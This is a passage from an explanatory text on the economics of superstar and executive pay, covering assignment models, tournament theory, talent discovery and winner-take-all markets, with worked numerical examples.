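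Kee Chung and Raymond Cox (1994) looked at the pattern of success instead. They counted artists' gold records and compared the counts with a Yule distribution, which arises when success breeds success. In this process, each new gold record usually goes to someone who already has some, and an artist with four is twice as likely to get it as an artist with two. Occasionally it goes to a newcomer. If newcomers are rare, the share of artists who end up with exactly k gold records approaches

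1 / (k × (k + 1))

If all artists are equally talented and their success follows a Yule process, half of those with gold records should have one, a sixth should have two, a twelfth should have three, and a tenth should have ten or more. Chung and Cox found that the actual counts followed this pattern. They took this as support for Adler's view that stars can emerge without greater talent, over Rosen's view that small differences in talent produce large differences in earnings.

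But the same counts could come from talent alone. If luck played no part, and half of all artists were good enough for exactly one gold record, a sixth for exactly two, and so on, the totals would be identical. Schulze made this point in reply, noting that people who choose by talent could also produce the snowball. Early sales may even be a sign of quality, as in MacDonald's model, where audiences learn from a performer's first appearances who is likely to be good. So Chung and Cox showed that luck could have produced the stars of popular music, but they could not show that it did.

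To separate talent from audience size, one would have to restart the same artists' careers and see whether the same ones became stars. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked for free.

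The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. If quality decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight. The first experiment displayed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads, which made their popularity much more noticeable.

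Downloads were more unequal in the eight worlds than in the independent group, and the winners differed from one world to another. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. Watts later gave the example of a song that came 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality, measured by the independent group's choices, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. According to Watts, a song in the top five for quality had about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five of a world, compared with about 10 percent if quality had made no difference.

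This is the strongest evidence that an early lead can turn into a hit by chance, because the songs stayed the same and only the choices of earlier listeners varied. It supports Adler's claim that popularity snowballs more than his explanation of why. Visitors to the site had little opportunity to discuss the songs, so they probably didn't follow the crowd to share a common culture. They may just have assumed that a popular song was worth a try. The experiment also compared unknown bands over a short period, with free songs and no money for promotion. It doesn't show how much better Beyoncé is than an average professional singer, or whether the advantage from a lucky hit would last through ten years of albums.

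Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) studied the careers of pianists who entered the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, which decides the order of play by lot. The order affected the judges' rankings, though it was unrelated to how well the pianists could play. Pianists who ranked higher went on to more successful careers, so a lucky draw could help a pianist for years.

Adler suggests that listeners settle on the winner because they want to hear whomever others are hearing. That may be so, but a prize also brings concert engagements, and a pianist who performs more may get better. Adler goes too far in calling success in the competition random. The order of play affected the rankings but did not determine them, and every finalist had already beaten many other pianists.

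### Why sport gives cleaner evidence

Sport offers a measure of performance that the music studies lack and that fame can't easily distort. Athletes attempt the same task under the same rules, and officials record the result. A runner's time doesn't depend on how many people have heard of her, and a club that picks a popular but mediocre striker will score fewer goals.

Adler thinks this makes sport a poor guide to art. A great wrestler in a country without wrestling may have to become a mediocre footballer, whereas an artist can invent a style that suits an unusual gift. Adler argues that without a common standard, artists' talents are hard to compare and probably differ less than athletes' do. The second claim doesn't obviously follow from the first, because if artists' talents can't be compared, no one can know that the differences between them are small. Still, a strong link between talent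 and pay in football would not prove that there is one in pop music.

Adler could cite little evidence, even from sport. In a 2003 survey of the subject, Bruce Seaman found only two studies of talent and income. In one, Claudio Lucifora and Rob Simmons found that pay among professional footballers in Italy was more skewed than talent. They attributed this to spectators who would rather watch a star than an equally good player they had barely heard of.

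That explanation would favour Adler, but the finding fits Rosen's superstar effect just as well. To tell the theories apart, researchers need to compare players with the same record on the field and see whether the better-known ones earn more. Even if they do, talent could still explain the difference, because goals and appearances leave out much of what a footballer does, such as a defender's positioning. Coaches and fans who notice such skills may make the player both famous and rich, and a study that measured only goals would then wrongly attribute the higher pay to popularity.

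A club can benefit from paying extra for a popular player. If two strikers score equally often but one sells 5,000 more tickets a match, that player is worth more to the club. But if those fans would otherwise have bought tickets to see someone else, most of the club's gain comes at other clubs' expense, and the league's total revenue hardly changes.

In baseball, which keeps more detailed records than football, Asher Blass (1992) found that batters' pay rose with experience rather than with productivity. Adler reads this as another sign that fans prefer familiar athletes. A simpler possible explanation is that fewer clubs are allowed to bid for young players. A major-league player generally needs about six years of service before he can sign with any club, so a young star may have only one possible employer while a veteran of the same ability has thirty.

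## What sets the top wage when firms do the hiring?

A singer can add listeners as long as people want to hear her, but a chief executive can run only one company at a time. The value of an executive's talent therefore depends on the size of the company that hires her. Economists use assignment models to work out which company will hire her and what it will have to pay. According to Autor, Jan Tinbergen introduced these models in the 1950s. Michael Sattinger later used them to show that pay can be much more skewed than ability, even in a perfectly competitive market.

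### Three people and three firms

Suppose three executives, Fred, Gita and Hana, have talents of 100, 101 and 102. Each extra unit of talent in the top job adds $100,000 a year to a small firm's earnings, $1 million to a medium firm's and $10 million to a large firm's.

The large firm gains the most from having Hana. If she and Gita swapped jobs, the medium firm would gain $1 million and the large firm would lose $10 million, so the large firm can always outbid the medium one for her. In the same way, the medium firm outbids the small one for Gita. The best person ends up at the largest firm, the second-best at the second-largest, and so on.

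Fred earns $200,000 because he could earn that in another occupation and plenty of people just like him would take his job. The medium firm would pay up to $1 million more for Gita than for Fred, and the large firm would pay up to $10 million more for Hana than for Gita.

| Person | Talent | Firm | Value of one more unit of talent | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 100 | Small | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
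| Gita | 101 | Medium | $1 million | $0.2m + $1m = $1.2 million |
| Hana | 102 | Large | $10 million | $1.2m + $10m = $11.2 million |

Hana is 1 percent more talented than Gita and earns about nine times as much.

The table shows the most each person could get. The small firm would offer Gita at most $300,000, so the medium firm could hire her for just over that. If it paid Gita that little, it would offer Hana at most $1.3 million, and the large firm could hire Hana for just over that. Hana's pay could therefore range from $1.3 million to $11.2 million, depending on how well she bargains. The pay of Ana, the route planner, also depended on bargaining when only one giant firm wanted her.

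Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, avoids this problem by assuming so many firms that each has a rival almost exactly its own size. Then there is nothing left to bargain over, and the wage of the person at rank i is

w[i] = w₀ + ∫₀ⁱ Yₐ(a[j], b[j]) × a′[j] dj

Ranks run from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and w₀ is the lowest-ranked person's pay, Fred's $200,000. At each rank j, a[j] is the person's talent, b[j] is the size of the firm that hires them, and Y is what the two produce together. Yₐ is the value of one more unit of talent at that firm, and a′[j] is how quickly talent rises with rank. Multiplying Yₐ by a′[j] gives how quickly pay rises with rank, and the integral adds up these increases from the bottom to rank i. "Size" can be anything that makes talent more valuable, so for an AI researcher it might be the computing budget.

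Because the steps add up from the bottom, pay depends on the people and firms lower in the ranking but not on those higher up. If the medium firm grew until a unit of talent was worth $3 million there, Gita's wage would rise to $3.2 million and Hana's to $13.2 million, even though neither Hana nor her employer had changed.

Hana's wage in the table equals her marginal product. If she leaves, Gita moves to the large firm, which loses $10 million, and Fred moves to the medium firm, which loses $1 million. The small firm hires someone like Fred, who gives up $200,000 worth of work elsewhere, bringing the total loss to $11.2 million. Terviö warned that textbooks usually define marginal product differently, as the extra output if an executive became slightly better and everyone stayed at the same firm. In his model, a better executive moves to a larger firm.

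Even when each executive earns exactly her marginal product, executives as a group can contribute more than they earn. If Gita and Hana both had only Fred's talent, the firms would lose $21 million a year, but the two women together earn only $12 million more than they would at Fred's wage. The amounts differ because either woman alone is easier to replace than both.

### How much better is the best chief executive?

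Nobody can observe executives' talent directly, but American public companies have to disclose what they pay their top officers. Terviö therefore used the model to infer differences in talent from pay. If a firm pays its executive $1 million more than a slightly smaller rival does, the difference in talent must be worth about $1 million to firms of that size. He also had to adjust the firms' market values, because they include the value of equipment the firms could sell and of future executives' work.

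Terviö found that executives' pay varied mainly because their firms differed, and that the implied differences in ability were small. In a 2003 version of the study, he estimated that if the heads of the 1,000 largest American firms had all been only as talented as the lowest-ranked among them, the loss would have been $25–37 billion. These executives earned $5 billion in total.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, estimated how much better the best executive is than the 250th-best. In their data for 2004, the 250th-largest firm was worth $25 billion, and a typical executive at that level earned $8.3 million. If this firm replaced its executive with the best one for a year at the same pay, its value would rise by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. The percentage is the same for firms of any size, so a $500 billion firm that replaced the best executive with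 the 250th-best would lose about $80 million.

Gabaix and Landier calculated that this tiny difference in talent would make the best executive's pay 6.3 times that of number 250. That is probably too high, because it assumes that the largest firm is 250 times the size of the 250th-largest. In 2004 a firm that large would have been worth more than $6 trillion, far more than any actual company. By the same formula, a $500 billion company would pay its chief executive only about 2.7 times as much as the 250th-largest firm would.

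Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016 percent from pay, rather than from measurements of what executives achieve, by assuming that firms compete for talent and pay no more than it is worth. Using the figure to argue that executives deserve their pay would therefore be circular. It does show how small an advantage would justify the pay, which is useful because critics often assume that an executive would have to be several times better than others to earn several times as much.

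### A firm's own size and the size of other firms

With the values that Gabaix and Landier considered most realistic, their formula for pay is

pay = D × (size of reference firm)^(2/3) × (size of own firm)^(1/3)

The reference firm is the 250th-largest, and its size represents the size of large firms in general. D is a constant that depends on how scarce talent is. The elasticity of pay is therefore two thirds with respect to the reference firm's size and one third with respect to a firm's own size.

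In any given year, executive pay rises with the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times as large as another pays its executive twice as much. If every firm becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold. Each firm's own growth doubles its executive's pay, and the other firms' growth multiplies it by four because they are all bidding more for the same people. A firm that stayed the same size while the rest grew eightfold would have to pay four times as much for a less talented executive than it had before.

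Gabaix and Landier tested the formula on the 1,000 largest American firms from 1992 to 2004. They estimated that the elasticity of pay was 0.37 with respect to a firm's own size and 0.72 with respect to the reference firm's size, close to the one third and two thirds that the formula predicts.

The two exponents are easy to mix up. One of Autor's slides gives pay as proportional to a firm's own size to the two-thirds power, but the chart on the previous slide shows one third. A firm a thousand times the size of another would pay 100 times as much under the two-thirds power, but 10 times as much under the one-third power.

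The distinction also matters for explaining why pay rose. The average value of the 500 largest American firms grew sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did executives' pay. In Gabaix and Landier's model, firm growth explains the whole increase. The relationship between pay and a firm's own size, in which pay rises with the one-third power of size, would alone predict an increase of only about 80 percent, making the rest look excessive.

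The formula fit less well across countries. In a sample of 17, the elasticity of pay to the size of a country's large firms was 0.38 rather than the predicted two thirds. Gabaix and Landier suspected that poor data explained the gap, though they also noted that Japanese firms' values soared in the 1980s without a similar rise in executives' pay.

### Pay before the 1970s

*Executive Compensation* (Frydman and Saks, 2010) uses data on the three best-paid officers at each of 101 large American companies from 1936 to 2005. Median pay, adjusted for inflation, barely changed from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, even though firms grew considerably. From 1980 to 2005, pay and firm size rose at almost the same rate.

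In an earlier version of their paper, Frydman and Saks (2007) reported that the relationship between pay and size across firms had been stable throughout, with larger firms always paying more than smaller ones. But Gabaix and Landier's explanation of the sixfold rise depends on a link between pay and firm size over time, which did not hold before the 1970s.

Gabaix and Landier suggest several possible reasons. More people may have acquired the skills to run a large company, or unions and social norms may have held pay down. Companies may also have promoted their own staff instead of poaching executives from each other, so no rivals were bidding. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007) favours social norms, which it says kept pay well below what executives were worth until the constraints loosened.

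Any of these could be true, but each would weaken the original explanation. If norms held pay down for thirty years and then loosened, some of the rise after 1980 was catching up, so firm growth can't account for all of it. Frydman and Saks also doubt that a change in executives' skills explains the break, because skills change gradually and the trend in pay changed sharply.

Pay and firm size may have moved together after 1980 only because both happened to be rising. The financial crisis was a better test because firm values fell and then recovered. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that firm value fell by 17 percent from 2007 to 2009 and pay fell by 28 percent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. Pay moved in the predicted direction both times, though not by the predicted amount. By 2011 firm value was within about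 1 percent of its 2007 level, while pay was still about 12 percent lower.

### Luck and managerial power

In 2001, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that executives earned more when their companies were merely lucky, for example when higher oil prices lifted the profits of every oil company. The effect was stronger in companies with weak governance, where shareholders have little control over management.

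A higher oil price makes every oil company worth more, so a good executive becomes more valuable to all of them and her employer may have to pay more to keep her. The assignment model therefore predicts some pay for luck, even though such pay can look like a sign that companies aren't paying for talent. The model does not explain as easily why badly governed companies pay more for luck than others do.

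Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried have a different explanation, usually called the managerial-power view. They argue that executives influence the directors who set their pay, and take as much as they can without provoking outrage. Stock options help executives do this because shareholders find them harder to value than a salary and because they look like a reward for performance.

This view also fits poorly with the history of pay. Frydman and Saks point out that governance doesn't seem to have been any stronger from the 1950s to the 1970s, when pay was low. Gabaix and Landier compared firms using an index of shareholder rights and takeover defences, and found that a large deterioration in governance (two standard deviations) was associated with only about 11 percent more pay. They acknowledge that the index is crude, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

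They also argue that a simple version of the managerial-power view predicts that pay rises too steeply with profits. If executives skimmed a fixed share of profits, a firm with eight times the profits would pay eight times as much, but it actually pays about twice as much. That rules out the simple version, but not one in which outrage limits executive pay more tightly at the largest firms.

In Gabaix and Landier's model, weak governance at some firms can also raise pay at the rest. If 10 percent of firms in the model insist on paying twice as much as others of their size, they bid up the price of talent and all executives' pay doubles. If 10 percent want to pay half as much, everyone's pay falls by only 9 percent. A comparison of well and badly governed firms would miss most of this effect, because the well-governed firms have to raise pay too. So the 11 percent difference may greatly understate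 how much bad governance has raised pay overall.

Even without any skimming, an executive's contribution to profits may differ from her contribution to output. In *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power*, Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout (2026) extend the assignment model to firms with only a few competitors. In their model, a better manager lowers the firm's costs, and the firm passes only part of the saving on to customers. The rest widens its markup, the gap between price and cost. They estimate that market power accounts for 45 percent of managers' pay on average, and for 80 percent of top managers' pay in 2019.

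In Bao and colleagues' model, managers earn what they are worth to the firm, but part of that worth comes at the expense of customers and competitors. Even so, the model implies that assigning managers to firms at random would have cut total output by 14 percent in 2019. This may be consistent with Gabaix and Landier's 0.016 percent, which compares two executives near the very top. Both papers inferred ability from a model, so neither figure is a direct measurement.

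### Top pay as a prize

In 1981, Rosen and Edward Lazear proposed that a company might pay its chief executive a great deal because the prospect of earning that salary motivates everyone below. In their tournament theory, employees compete for promotion, and the best performer gets the higher salary. The company only has to rank them, which is often easier than measuring what each one produced.

An employee will make an extra effort if

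rise in the chance of winning × (winner's pay − loser's pay) > cost of the effort

Suppose a vice-president would work long hours for a year only if it were worth at least $100,000 to her, and doing so would raise her chance of becoming chief executive by 5 percentage points. For the prospect of promotion to motivate her, the chief executive has to earn at least $2 million more than she does. If promotion depends more on luck, so that the same effort raises her chance by only 1 point, the gap has to be at least $10 million. In this example, uncertainty about promotion raises top pay even though the employer isn't betting on what whoever is promoted will produce.

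Tournament theory explains why someone's pay might triple on the day of a promotion, even though her ability hasn't changed. The assignment model also explains this, because her ability affects the whole company in the new job. Studies of professional golf have found that players score better when the prizes are larger, which shows that prizes can motivate people, but not that boards set executives' pay for that purpose.

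Tournament theory has more trouble explaining outside hires, since a large salary for an outsider rewards none of the vice-presidents who competed for the job. The theory also gives no obvious reason why pay should rise and fall with the stock market.

Gabaix, who supports the market explanation, makes a broader reply to incentive theories in a passage that Autor reproduces. He argues that incentives determine the form of pay, such as how much of it is in shares, while competition for talent determines the average level. *The Effect of Risk on the CEO Market* applies this argument to risky firms, which pay more than safe ones because executives dislike risk. If every firm became riskier, pay would stay the same, because no firm would have become less attractive relative to the others. This reply works better against theories of bonuses and shares than against tournament theory, which concerns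 the size of the pay gap between one job and the next.

### How well firms can rank executives

All the calculations from the assignment model assume that executives can be ranked on a single scale. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) casts doubt on this. It separates "leaders", who mostly hold high-level meetings across several functions, from "managers", who mostly meet people one at a time. Firms run by leaders did better, but the study attributes this to some firms having the wrong type of executive, not to leaders being better for every firm. If so, the best person for the largest company may be a poor choice for the next largest, and fewer firms will bid for the same people.

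Executives also change companies less often than the model implies. *Do Frictions Matter in the Market for Chief Executives?* (Chollete and Merkurieva, 2022) estimates that the difficulty of finding and replacing executives lowers welfare by 40 percent compared with a market where everyone could move freely. A company that can't easily replace its executive may have to pay her more than the formula predicts, and an executive with few other offers may have to accept less.

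In Gabaix and Landier's model, "talent" means expected talent, which firms judge from an executive's record. They think true talent varies more than their 0.016 percent figure. The assignment model is therefore compatible with both explanations of top pay. A large firm may pay a high price for a known advantage of 1 percent, or for a record that makes a 1 percent advantage the best guess. Terviö took up the second possibility in 2009, with a model in which firms can discover talent only by hiring people.

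## What happens to pay when nobody yet knows who is good?

Rosen's model leaves out the start of a star's career, when nobody can yet judge how good the performer is. *The Economics of Rising Stars* (MacDonald, 1988) adds this stage. In its model, performers can work for two periods. Each performance is either good or bad, everyone can see which, and someone who does well in the first period is more likely to do well in the second.

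An invented example shows how this affects pay. A quarter of new singers are strong and have a 90 percent chance of a good season. The rest are weak and have a 10 percent chance. Nobody can tell them apart, so any newcomer's chance of a good season is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30 percent

After a good first season, the chance that a singer is strong rises from 25 to 75 percent, which makes the chance of a good second season 70 percent. After a bad first season, that chance is only about 13 percent.

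Suppose a good concert is worth $50 to a listener, a bad one is worth nothing, and the time an evening out takes is worth $10. Rosen's price formula still works, with expected quality in place of known quality. Listeners will pay up to $5 to hear a newcomer and up to $25 to hear a singer who has had a good season. A concert by a singer who has had a bad season is worth about $6 on average, less than the listener's time, so nobody would come even for free and the singer has to find another occupation.

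Schulze explains that the survivors in MacDonald's model also draw larger crowds, because hearing them is less of a risk. If a newcomer sells 2,000 tickets in a season and a survivor sells 5,600, the newcomer earns $10,000 and the survivor earns $140,000. The survivor earns fourteen times as much after one good season, despite singing no better than before. A quarter of the survivors are weak singers who were lucky, and they earn as much as the strong ones.

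A new singer might accept $10,000 for the first season even if another job would pay $40,000. The singer gives up $30,000 that season for a 30 percent chance of earning $100,000 more than the other job pays in the second, and so comes out even on average. MacDonald's abstract describes the same pattern, in which only the young enter, they earn well below what they could get elsewhere, and the few who succeed earn a great deal.

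Hamlen's work on record sales gives this account some support. Schulze reports that voice quality mattered less for albums than for singles, since album buyers could judge a singer by earlier success with singles. But album buyers may also have wanted the singer their friends followed, as Adler would expect.

### When a trial costs more than a newcomer can pay

In MacDonald's model, newcomers pay for their own trial by giving up other earnings. A film actor usually can't, because a film costs millions and working for nothing saves the studio only an actor's wage. In 2009, Terviö modeled such an occupation. In his model, employers can discover people's talent only by putting them to work, and everyone sees the result. Newcomers can't pay for the trial or commit to working for low pay afterwards.

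In his lecture slides, Autor illustrates Terviö's model with a film industry. Actors' talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody knows an actor's talent before the first film. A film costs $4 million to make, not counting the star's pay, and its quality equals the star's talent. Each actor can make up to sixteen films and has no other job worth taking. Anyone can start a studio, and studios care only about average profits.

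A novice works for nothing and makes a film of quality 50 on average. New studios keep opening until such a film just breaks even. This happens when audiences pay $80,000 per unit of quality, because the average novice's film then earns 50 × $80,000 = $4 million, which is what it costs to make.

After the first film, everyone knows the actor's talent. A film with an actor of talent 90 brings in $7.2 million, and studios bid against each other until she gets the whole $3.2 million that remains after costs. A veteran's pay per film is therefore

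$80,000 × talent − $4 million

This formula gives zero for an actor of talent 50 and $4 million for one of talent 100. Actors below 50 leave, because an untried novice is a better prospect.

The average veteran has a talent of 75 and earns $2 million a film, or $30 million over the fifteen remaining films. Half of all novices become veterans, so the chance to make a first film is worth $15 million on average to a novice.

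To find the average quality of films, take two novices, one of whom stays. Together they make two films as novices and fifteen as a veteran, so the average is

(2 × 50 + 15 × 75) / 17 ≈ 72

A studio has little reason to try more novices than this. If it discovers someone of talent 90, it makes $3.2 million on her first film, but rival studios then bid up her pay for her next fifteen films. The studio therefore bears the full cost of its failures but keeps only the first film's profit from its successes.

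### When novices can pay for the trial

If novices could borrow or use savings to pay the studio for a first film, many would gladly do so, given what the chance is worth. Studios would then try more people and could be choosier about whom they keep. As more good actors were discovered, the price of quality would fall, and the chance of a first film would become less valuable until it was worth exactly what novices paid for it.

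Autor assumes in his slides that the cut-off for staying in films rises to 80. A short calculation gives the same number. Let t be the cut-off divided by 100.

- The weakest veteran earns nothing, so the price of a unit of quality is $40,000/t.
- A novice's film brings in 50 times that price, or $2 million/t. The novice has to pay the rest of the cost, $4 million − $2 million/t.
- A novice becomes a veteran with probability 1 − t and is then, on average, 50 × (1 − t) units above the cut-off for fifteen films. The novice's expected later earnings are therefore $30 million × (1 − t)²/t.

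Setting the payment equal to the expected later earnings and simplifying gives

15 × (1 − t)² = 2t − 1

At t = 0.8, both sides equal 0.6. The equation's only other solution is above 1, which would mean a cut-off higher than anyone's talent.

With a cut-off of 80, quality costs $50,000 a unit and a novice's film brings in $2.5 million, so the novice pays $1.5 million. One novice in five stays. Those who stay have an average talent of 90 and earn $500,000 a film, or $7.5 million over fifteen films. A novice therefore earns an average of $1.5 million from later films, which equals the payment. Five novices make five films and the one who stays makes fifteen more, so average quality is (5 × 50 + 15 × 90) / 20 = 80.

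| | Novices can't pay | Novices can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Talent needed to stay | 50 | 80 |
| Average talent of veterans | 75 | 90 |
| Share of films starring a novice | 12% | 25% |
| Average quality of films | 72 | 80 |
| Price of one unit of quality | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Top star's pay per film | $4 million | $1 million |
| Average veteran's pay after the first film | $30 million | $7.5 million |
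| Novice's pay for the first film | $0 | −$1.5 million |
| Novice's expected gain over a career | $15 million | $0 |

A cut-off of 80 also gives the highest possible average quality. With a cut-off of 70 the average would be 78.6, and with 90 it would be 77, because studios would use too many films for trials. An actor of talent 60 will probably make a better next film than a novice, but casting that actor gives up a one-in-five chance of discovering someone who would average 90 for fifteen films.

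### Why the same star earns a quarter as much

The top star has talent 100 in both columns of the table, and everyone knows it, yet her pay falls from $4 million to $1 million a film.

The star earns her marginal product whether or not novices can pay. If they can't, a studio that loses her has to use a novice, and the film loses 50 units of quality worth $80,000 each, or $4 million. If they can, the studio could replace her with an actor of talent 80, and the film would lose 20 units worth $50,000 each, or $1 million. Her employer isn't gambling on her in either case. She earns more when novices can't pay because studios have gambled on too few other people, so her substitutes are worse.

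Passable actors also gain when novices can't pay to be hired. An actor of talent 60 then earns $800,000 a film, but would be out of work if novices could pay. When they can't, three fifths of all veterans have talent between 50 and 80. Terviö calls these veterans "mediocre workers", and they keep jobs that would otherwise go to people nobody has tried.

Autor concludes that talent "is not fundamentally scarce" but that discovering it is costly. The example assumes that talent is plentiful, since one person in five has talent above 80. If only one person in a million could do the job well, good performers would be scarce even if studios tried everyone they could afford to. The model explains how known talent can be scarce when talent itself is not, but showing that this is true of a particular occupation requires evidence from that occupation.

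Long contracts would solve the problem just as well as payments by novices would. If a studio could sign novices for all sixteen films at almost no pay, with quality at $50,000 a unit, it would lose $1.5 million on each novice's first film. One in five novices would then earn it $7.5 million, so it would break even with the same cut-off of 80. Hollywood studios once came closer to this arrangement by signing actors to exclusive contracts of up to seven years. Baseball clubs still come closer to it, because their young players can't yet sign with rivals.

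This adds to the usual account of free agency, the right of players to choose their employer. Robert Frank wrote in The American Prospect that star athletes used to earn only a fraction of their economic value because clubs couldn't compete for them. In the film example, ending long contracts would raise the top star's pay from almost nothing to $4 million a film. Only $1 million of that is money the studio used to keep. The other $3 million comes from the higher price of talent once studios stop trying so many novices. Real leagues differ in many ways, notably in having a fixed number of teams, so these proportions don't carry over to baseball.

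Rich novices have an advantage in this market. A film with a novice already breaks even, so a novice who paid the studio even a small amount would be cast ahead of all the others.

### Evidence from football managers and online workers

Football management in England is a good place to look for mediocre veterans because it is a superstar occupation with good records of individual performance. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022) uses four decades of results to estimate how much ability experienced managers had shown by the time a new club hired them. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent novice, and around 40 percent fell below a stricter hiring standard, comparable to the 80 in the film example.

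The larger figure fits Terviö's model well. The smaller one is harder to explain, because in the model nobody hires a veteran who is worse than the average novice. According to the study, this happens because clubs short of cash prefer an experienced manager of low ability to a novice who might turn out much better. Such a club may not survive a disastrous season long enough to benefit from a good one. Some of these managers may also have had skills that match results don't show, or clubs may have judged them badly.

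Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested the idea by hiring untried people on oDesk, an online marketplace where employers hired freelancers around the world. She hired 952 people at random from 3,767 applicants for data-entry jobs of about ten hours and used the remaining applicants as the comparison group. When the workers finished, she posted either a coarse or a detailed evaluation of each one that other employers could read.

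Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned about three times as much from other employers as inexperienced applicants in the comparison group. Because she chose people at random, greater ability or motivation can't explain the difference. Detailed evaluations also improved workers' later employment more than coarse ones did. Both evaluation groups had done the same job, so this difference must come from what employers learned about them, not from typing practice.

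The workers might have gained by taking jobs from others, so Pallais estimated the effect on the whole marketplace. She found that under plausible assumptions the benefits exceeded the cost of the experiment.

This is good evidence that employers can try too few newcomers even when a trial costs only a few dozen dollars. It is little help in judging how much this raises pay at the top, because data entry has no superstars.

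### Are there too many hopefuls?

Frank and Cook (1996) raise the opposite worry in a chapter of *The Winner-Take-All Society* called "Too Many Contestants?". Their main reason is that each new contestant makes the others less likely to win but doesn't consider this when deciding to enter. Frank compares this to pollution, where people ignore the harm they do to others. He adds that contestants tend to overestimate their own chances, which makes the problem worse.

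Another contestant might turn out to be the best, but the benefit of adding one shrinks quickly as the number of contestants grows. Frank points out that the fastest runner in a school of 1,001 pupils will be, on average, only imperceptibly faster than the fastest in a school of 1,000.

Suppose contestants have talents spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the best of them will work. Each unit of the winner's talent is worth $100,000 to the audience, and every contestant gives up a job paying $40,000. With n contestants, the winner's talent averages 100 × n/(n + 1), so the nth contestant adds

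$10 million / (n × (n + 1))

The fifteenth contestant adds about $41,700 and the sixteenth about $36,800. The best number is therefore fifteen.

If the winner receives everything the performance is worth, far more people will enter. With n contestants, each can expect to win $10 million/(n + 1), which falls to the $40,000 they could earn elsewhere when n reaches 249. The last 234 raise the winner's average talent from 93.75 to 99.6, an improvement worth about $585,000 to the audience, but they give up jobs worth nearly $9.4 million in total. In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, a 2013 restatement of the argument, Frank and Cook write that such markets can attract a "wastefully large share of inputs".

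Large prizes don't attract too many people if the prize equals the value of the winner's lead over the next-best performer, which is all that stars can charge for in Rosen's theory. With fifteen contestants, the winner leads the runner-up by 6.25 units on average, worth $625,000. A one-in-fifteen chance of $625,000 is worth about $41,700, the same amount that the fifteenth contestant adds. A sixteenth would expect less than $40,000 and stay out.

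Frank and Cook's argument is stronger where winners earn more than their lead over rivals is worth. In the example of Adler's theory, Mia earned nearly $500 million, although Zoe, an equally good singer, could have replaced her in the long run. Thousands of singers might compete for that prize without making music any better.

Lawsuits are another example. Frank observes that a client would be wise to pay millions for a lawyer who raises the chance of winning a $1 billion case by one percentage point. The improvement is worth $10 million to the client but costs the other side the same amount. If talented people become lawyers to compete for such fees, society may gain very little.

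### Too many hopefuls and too few trials

Terviö's claim is about how many people employers try out, while Frank and Cook's is about how many people give up other work to compete. Both claims can be true, because employers in an industry can try out too few people even when too many have given up other work to compete.

A shortage of trials can attract too many hopefuls. When novices can't pay, a first film is worth $15 million on average to the actor who gets it. If hopefuls could earn $40,000 a year in ordinary jobs, they might together give up as much as 375 years of work competing for one part. Waiting tables between auditions doesn't help a studio discover who can act, so almost all of that effort is wasted. When novices pay $1.5 million for the part, they gain nothing on average from getting it, so they have no reason to wait for it.

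The claims do conflict when contestants are overconfident and can pay for their own trials. Novices who overestimate their ability would pay more than $1.5 million, and studios would try too many of them. If this raised the cut-off to 90, the average quality of films would be 77, lower than at a cut-off of 80 but still higher than the 72 that studios achieve when novices can't pay. So in this example, a moderate excess of trials does less harm than a severe shortage.

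The two views also have different implications for taxes. Frank argues that taxing top earners more heavily may increase economic growth by steering people into more useful careers. In the film example, when novices can't pay, a 50 percent tax on veterans' earnings would shorten the queue without changing the films. Studios choose their cut-off by comparing veterans with novices who work for nothing, and the tax doesn't affect that comparison.

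When novices do pay for a first film, the same tax would make them less willing to. The cut-off would fall from 80 to about 74, though average film quality would drop only from 80 to 79.5.

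## Why would an employer pay for output it has not yet seen?

Untried actors in Terviö's model work for nothing, so an employer who pays a large sum before seeing any output must have a reason that the studios in the model lack.

### A small chance of a very large result

A chemist with a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing a battery worth $20 billion to her employer has an expected output of $20 million. A risk-neutral company would pay her up to that amount, even though she will almost certainly invent nothing.

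If the company hires 100 such chemists for $15 million each, it spends $1.5 billion on people whose expected output is $2 billion. There is still a 90 percent chance that none of them succeeds. Only a very rich company, or one whose investors spread their money widely, can treat this as a good deal.

When successes are rare, an employer also has trouble noticing that it has misjudged the odds. If the true chance were 1 in 5,000, each chemist would be worth only $4 million, and the company would lose $11 million on each. But a hundred failures in a row would be likely either way (90 percent at the odds the company assumed, 98 percent at the true odds), so the company would learn almost nothing from them. With people like Dan, who succeed one time in ten, an employer would soon discover its mistake.

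### Keeping the successes and replacing the failures

An employer can get more from hiring a risky worker than that worker's average output if it can act on what it learns about them. Suppose two workers cost the same. The safe one produces $100,000 a year. The risky one is equally likely to produce $180,000 a year or nothing. After one year, the employer finds out which and can replace a failure with a safe worker.

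| Average value to the employer, before the ordinary wage | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe worker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Risky worker, if a star stays at the same wage | $90,000 | $140,000 | $230,000 |
| Risky worker, if rivals bid up a star's wage | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |

In the second row, the risky worker is worth $30,000 more than the safe one over two years, despite producing less on average in the first year. This is the option value that Lazear described.

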